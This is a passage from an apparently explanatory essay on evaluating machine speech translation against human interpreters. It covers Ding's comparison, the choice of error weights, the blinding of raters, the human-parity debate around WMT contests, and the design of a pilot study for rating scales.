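| 4, interview | 17.4 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 6 | 1 |

On Text 4, System E scored 14.4, better than System B and 10 of the 26 interpreters. Systems A and D scored worse than every interpreter on all four texts.

System B's result of beating 22 of 26 people depends on who those people were. It beat all 12 students on both parts of the speech, so more than half of its wins were against students. For an organiser who would otherwise hire professionals, the last column is the relevant comparison. It shows that System B beat most of the professionals on the speech but only one on each part of the interview.

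The reversal occurred because System B's errors at least doubled on the interview, while the professionals made fewer errors than on the speech. But there was only one recording of each kind, so the cause could be the lack of a script, the faster pace, the two voices or something about these particular speakers. In Fantinuoli and Prandi's study, the machine nearly matched the interpreters on content, although four of the five speakers spoke without a script. Lu and Fantinuoli also describe a 2022 comparison in which Lu found mixed results for a prepared speech and an improvised presentation.

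An output can rank high among interpreters and still be unsafe to rely on. On Text 2, System B made five major errors in about 25 segments, damaging roughly one key message in five, and on Text 3 it made 11 major errors.

People and machines also made different kinds of errors. The table compares System B on Text 2 with the average of the eight best interpreters.

| Error | System B | Eight best interpreters |
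|---|---|---|
| Major distortion of meaning | 4 | 1.2 |
| Minor shift of meaning | 9 | 2.4 |
| Omitted detail | 0 | 5.9 |
| Omitted list item | 0 | 4.5 |

Amodei said of the steady progress of AI models that "that march has just been constant", and four of the five systems, but none of the interpreters, translated "march" as the month. System B merged the guest's "thank you for having me" with the interviewer's reply, "Not at all", so that the guest gave thanks for not having to attend in person. Ding argues that an omission leaves listeners with less information, whereas a distortion can leave them with wrong information and no sign that it is wrong. This is plausible, but Ding did not test what listeners understood.

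The weaker interpreters also omitted things, but key messages made up a larger share of their omissions. On Text 2, the eight best interpreters lost an average of 1.5 key messages and 10.4 details, while the eight worst lost 9.0 and 19.3. Strategic omission therefore seems to be a skill of good interpreters. A scoring rule that did not penalize any omissions, on the grounds that interpreters work under pressure, would hide this difference.

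### How many small errors equal a large one

The decision to count a major error as five minor ones can determine whether the person or the machine wins. On Text 2, System B made 5 major and 10 minor errors, and Ding's interpreter 028 made 2 major and 23 minor ones. The interpreter has fewer penalty points if a major error counts as five minor ones (33 to 35), but System B has fewer if it counts as four (30 to 31).

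| Minor errors that equal one major error | System B | Interpreter 028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 + 10/3 = 8.3 | 2 + 23/3 = 9.7 |
| 5 | 5 + 10/5 = 7.0 | 2 + 23/5 = 6.6 |
| 10 | 5 + 10/10 = 6.0 | 2 + 23/10 = 4.3 |

If *w* is the number of minor errors that equal a major one, the machine's score, 5 + 10/*w*, equals the interpreter's, 2 + 23/*w*, when *w* = 13/3, or about 4.3. The machine has the better score below that value and the interpreter above it. Ding took the ratio from an informal poll of ten interpreters, whose most common answer was 5. If listeners would have said 4, the machine should have come out ahead. Freitag and colleagues also used a weight of 5, for written translation, but they chose it for stable rankings, so it doesn't settle what ratio listeners would give.

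The interpreter's lead of 0.4 points is also smaller than the likely error in the scores. Two more minor errors would have erased it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* analysed translation data in which the overlap between two raters' marks (F1) was .33 for minor errors and .45 for major ones. Minor errors make up 4.6 of the interpreter's 6.6 points but only 2.0 of the machine's 7.0, so the interpreter's score is probably less certain.

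Ding recalculated all the rankings with other weights. On Text 2, System B beat 22 interpreters with a ratio of 3, 21 with a ratio of 5, 18 with a ratio of 10, and 15 when only major errors counted. On Text 3 it beat three interpreters under every weighting, and on Text 4 it beat five or six. Its poor result on the interview therefore holds whichever weights are used, but its exact rank on the speech depends on them.

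Any single ratio still treats all major errors as equally harmful. Both of interpreter 028's major errors were omissions, and four of System B's five were distortions. If a researcher counted a major distortion as two major errors, the interpreter would stay at 6.6 and System B would rise to 11.0. Nobody has shown that two is the right weight. Researchers can fix the weights before they see any scores, so that they don't choose weights to suit the results. They can also publish the number of errors of each kind so that readers can apply their own weights.

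### Hiding who produced the output

Ding removed the systems' names and mixed the five machine outputs for each text with the five human transcripts, so the two raters scored ten at a time without being told which were which. Ding doubts that this fully hid the source, because an experienced interpreter would recognise some of the weaker systems' sentences as a machine's. If the raters were stricter with output they took for a machine's, the machines' scores on the speech, though good, would be too low. The same strictness could also have exaggerated the gap between the speech and the interview, because machine output was easier to recognise in the interview.

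The paper's main text describes transcripts with a column for the speech-recognition output, but an appendix rules out access to that output during the blind round. Such a column could reveal which outputs came from machines, because it would show recognition errors. When Sunak said "raw computing power", for example, System E recognised "rule computing power" and translated that. The final comparison also takes only the machines' scores from the blind round. The interpreters' scores come from the earlier round, in which the raters listened to recordings and so knew they were judging people. Comparing the 20 machine outputs with the 20 human transcripts from the blind round would have been a smaller but fairer test.

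*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) measured how much labels naming the author can affect people's judgments of style. The researchers showed 556 people pairs of passages that retold the same trivial story in a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. In each pair, one passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants chose the passage that matched the style better. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels.

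The labels may have less effect on raters who check an output against the original, because the accuracy of an interpretation is less a matter of taste than literary style. The labels also named Queneau, and some people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with plainer labels, but this time all the judges were language models. These models were more biased than people. Together, thirteen models chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped, so a researcher who uses a model as a judge has to hide the source from it too.

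Researchers can check blinding by asking raters, after they have scored each transcript, whether they think a person or a machine produced it. If a rater identifies 28 of 40 correctly, when guessing would give about 20, the blinding has failed for that rater. This does not prove bias, since raters may guess "machine" just because an output is bad. A stronger check is to give the same transcripts to two groups of raters, with the label "interpreter" or "machine" assigned at random. Because the words are identical, any reliable difference between the average scores comes from the label. This difference estimates how far raters' beliefs shift the intercept in the measurement invariance model. The drawback is that researchers have to mislead the raters and explain this to them afterwards.

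### The dispute over human parity in translation

Even raters who don't know whether a text came from a person or a machine can reach different verdicts depending on their training and how much of the text they see. Researchers in written translation learned this in 2018, when Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowdworkers rated the sentences one at a time, and their scores did not differ significantly between the system and professional translators. Under this definition, a small or careless study makes parity easier to reach, because noisy scores rarely differ significantly.

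In 2018 Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole articles. On how well the meaning came across, the translators had no clear preference between single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole articles. Some faults don't show in a single sentence. If a system calls a charity the "Sunrise Fund" in one sentence and the "Dawn Foundation" in the next, both sentences read well, but a reader of the article may think there are two charities.

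Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the same claim in 2018 and found other reasons to doubt it. Many of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate again. When they kept only text originally written in Chinese, raters judged the human translations better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions than raters without that training did.

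The annual WMT contest now addresses all these objections. In 2025 professional raters judged translations in the context of whole documents, and the organisers used only texts originally written in the source language. For several kinds of text, they also chose the documents that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the winning group for 6 of 15 language pairs, while the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in it for 14. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, used the errors that raters marked in the contest to trace the change over time. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024. Raters had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human translation's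 segments, depending on the language pair.

In written translation, the best systems now often outscore the human translation under conditions their critics asked for. Ding's results show that the same can't be assumed of interpreting, where one machine can look strong on a speech and weak on an interview.

The choice of human work to represent "human quality" also matters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the entries in the 2026 contest. Human translators who had corrected a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3, while those who had started from nothing averaged 13.3. The paper warns that the model may favour wording that stays close to the source text, as corrected machine drafts tend to do, and that only human ratings can settle this. If people confirm the ranking, a machine could beat or lose to "human translation"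 in the same contest, depending on how the humans had worked.

Ten of the language pairs in the 2026 contest had no human translation, so the contest can rank machines in those pairs but can't show how they compare with people. *In the Blind* describes an attempt to fill the gap by having a program select the best of many machine translations. Human raters placed the result level with the leading entries when the program kept a translation from one of the strongest models, but up to 17 points behind them on the scale from 0 to 100 when it did not. Because its quality varies this much, such a substitute cannot serve as a fixed standard for human quality.

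As systems improve, their scores also crowd the top of the scale, where raters can't easily distinguish them. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language in the 2024 contest almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the leading English–Spanish systems made hardly any errors. In *North Small Translate* (2026), people rated one strong system on both the 2024 and the 2026 texts. For widely used languages, the 2024 texts were nearly solved and the 2026 texts were much harder. Ding had the opposite problem, with output too bad for the lowest band, and could fix it by adding a band. Adding one at the top rarely helps, because raters can't find differences that the texts don't produce, so harder texts are the better remedy.

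### Keeping, adapting or replacing a scale

A pilot study can test whether an existing scale suits a comparison. Suppose an organiser wants to compare interpreters with a machine at question-and-answer sessions. A researcher takes 20 one-minute passages from earlier sessions and obtains two human and two machine versions of each, 80 in all. Twelve raters each score one version of every passage without knowing its source, so each version gets three scores. The raters write a reason for every score below the maximum. Separately, listeners who don't know the original language answer questions about what the speakers said.

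| What the pilot finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every fault has a place on the scale, raters agree equally well about both sources, and equal scores go with equal understanding | Use the scale unchanged |
| Some outputs are worse than the lowest point describes | Add a point at the bottom |
| Most outputs from both sources get the top score | Use harder passages |
| An output fits two points, or raters' reasons show that they read a definition differently | Add a rule |
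| A fault that matters to listeners belongs to no criterion | Add a scale for that quality |
| Equal scores go with unequal understanding, even after the rules have changed | Write a new scale, or measure understanding directly |

Before rating starts, two people read half of the outputs from each source and check whether a scale point covers each fault they find. For example, scales for meaning and language quality do not cover captions that change after the audience has read them. If the audience minds such changes, the study needs another scale.

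After the rating, the researcher calculates the average squared difference between raters for each source, which Fantinuoli and Prandi's published figures did not allow. With 40 outputs from each source and three scores for each output, chance alone can easily make one average one and a half times as large as the other, so the scale can stay as it is if the difference is no larger than that. If the average for interpreters is more than twice the average for the machine, the researcher should read the raters' reasons, which may show that the scale needs a rule about omissions.

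Researchers can check for a bias that all the raters share by comparing how well listeners answer questions about interpreter and machine outputs with the same accuracy score. If listeners answered 70% of the questions correctly after hearing the interpreters and 55% after hearing the machine, raters are probably missing errors in the machine's fluent sentences. With about 200 answers for each source, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

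Even with a fair scale, a small gap in understanding would appear between outputs with the same score if one source is better on average. Suppose the interpreters average 5 out of 6 and the machine 4, and the scores have a reliability of .70. An interpreter's output that scored 4.5 was probably rated slightly too low, with a true quality of about 5 − .70 × 0.5, or 4.65. A machine's output with the same score was probably rated slightly too high, with a true quality of about 4 + .70 × 0.5, or 4.35. If each point on the scale is worth ten percentage points of understanding, the researcher should expect a gap of 3 percentage points and attribute only the excess to the scale.

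When the gap is too large, the researcher can first try a new rule, such as telling raters to check each claim against the original before they consider how well the sentence reads, and have new raters score the same outputs. If the gap remains, raters can't detect what listeners are losing, and the researcher should either use the comprehension questions as the measure or build a new scale around the errors that misled listeners.

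The pilot also shows whether the result will depend on an arbitrary choice of error weights. If the scores combine several kinds of error, the researcher can calculate the weight at which the two sources would tie, as with System B and interpreter 028. If that weight is within the range reasonable people would choose, the study should report each kind of error separately instead of declaring a winner on the total score.

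If the pilot leads to any change in the scale, the main study needs new passages, because definitions adjusted to fit one set of faults will work better on that set than on the next.
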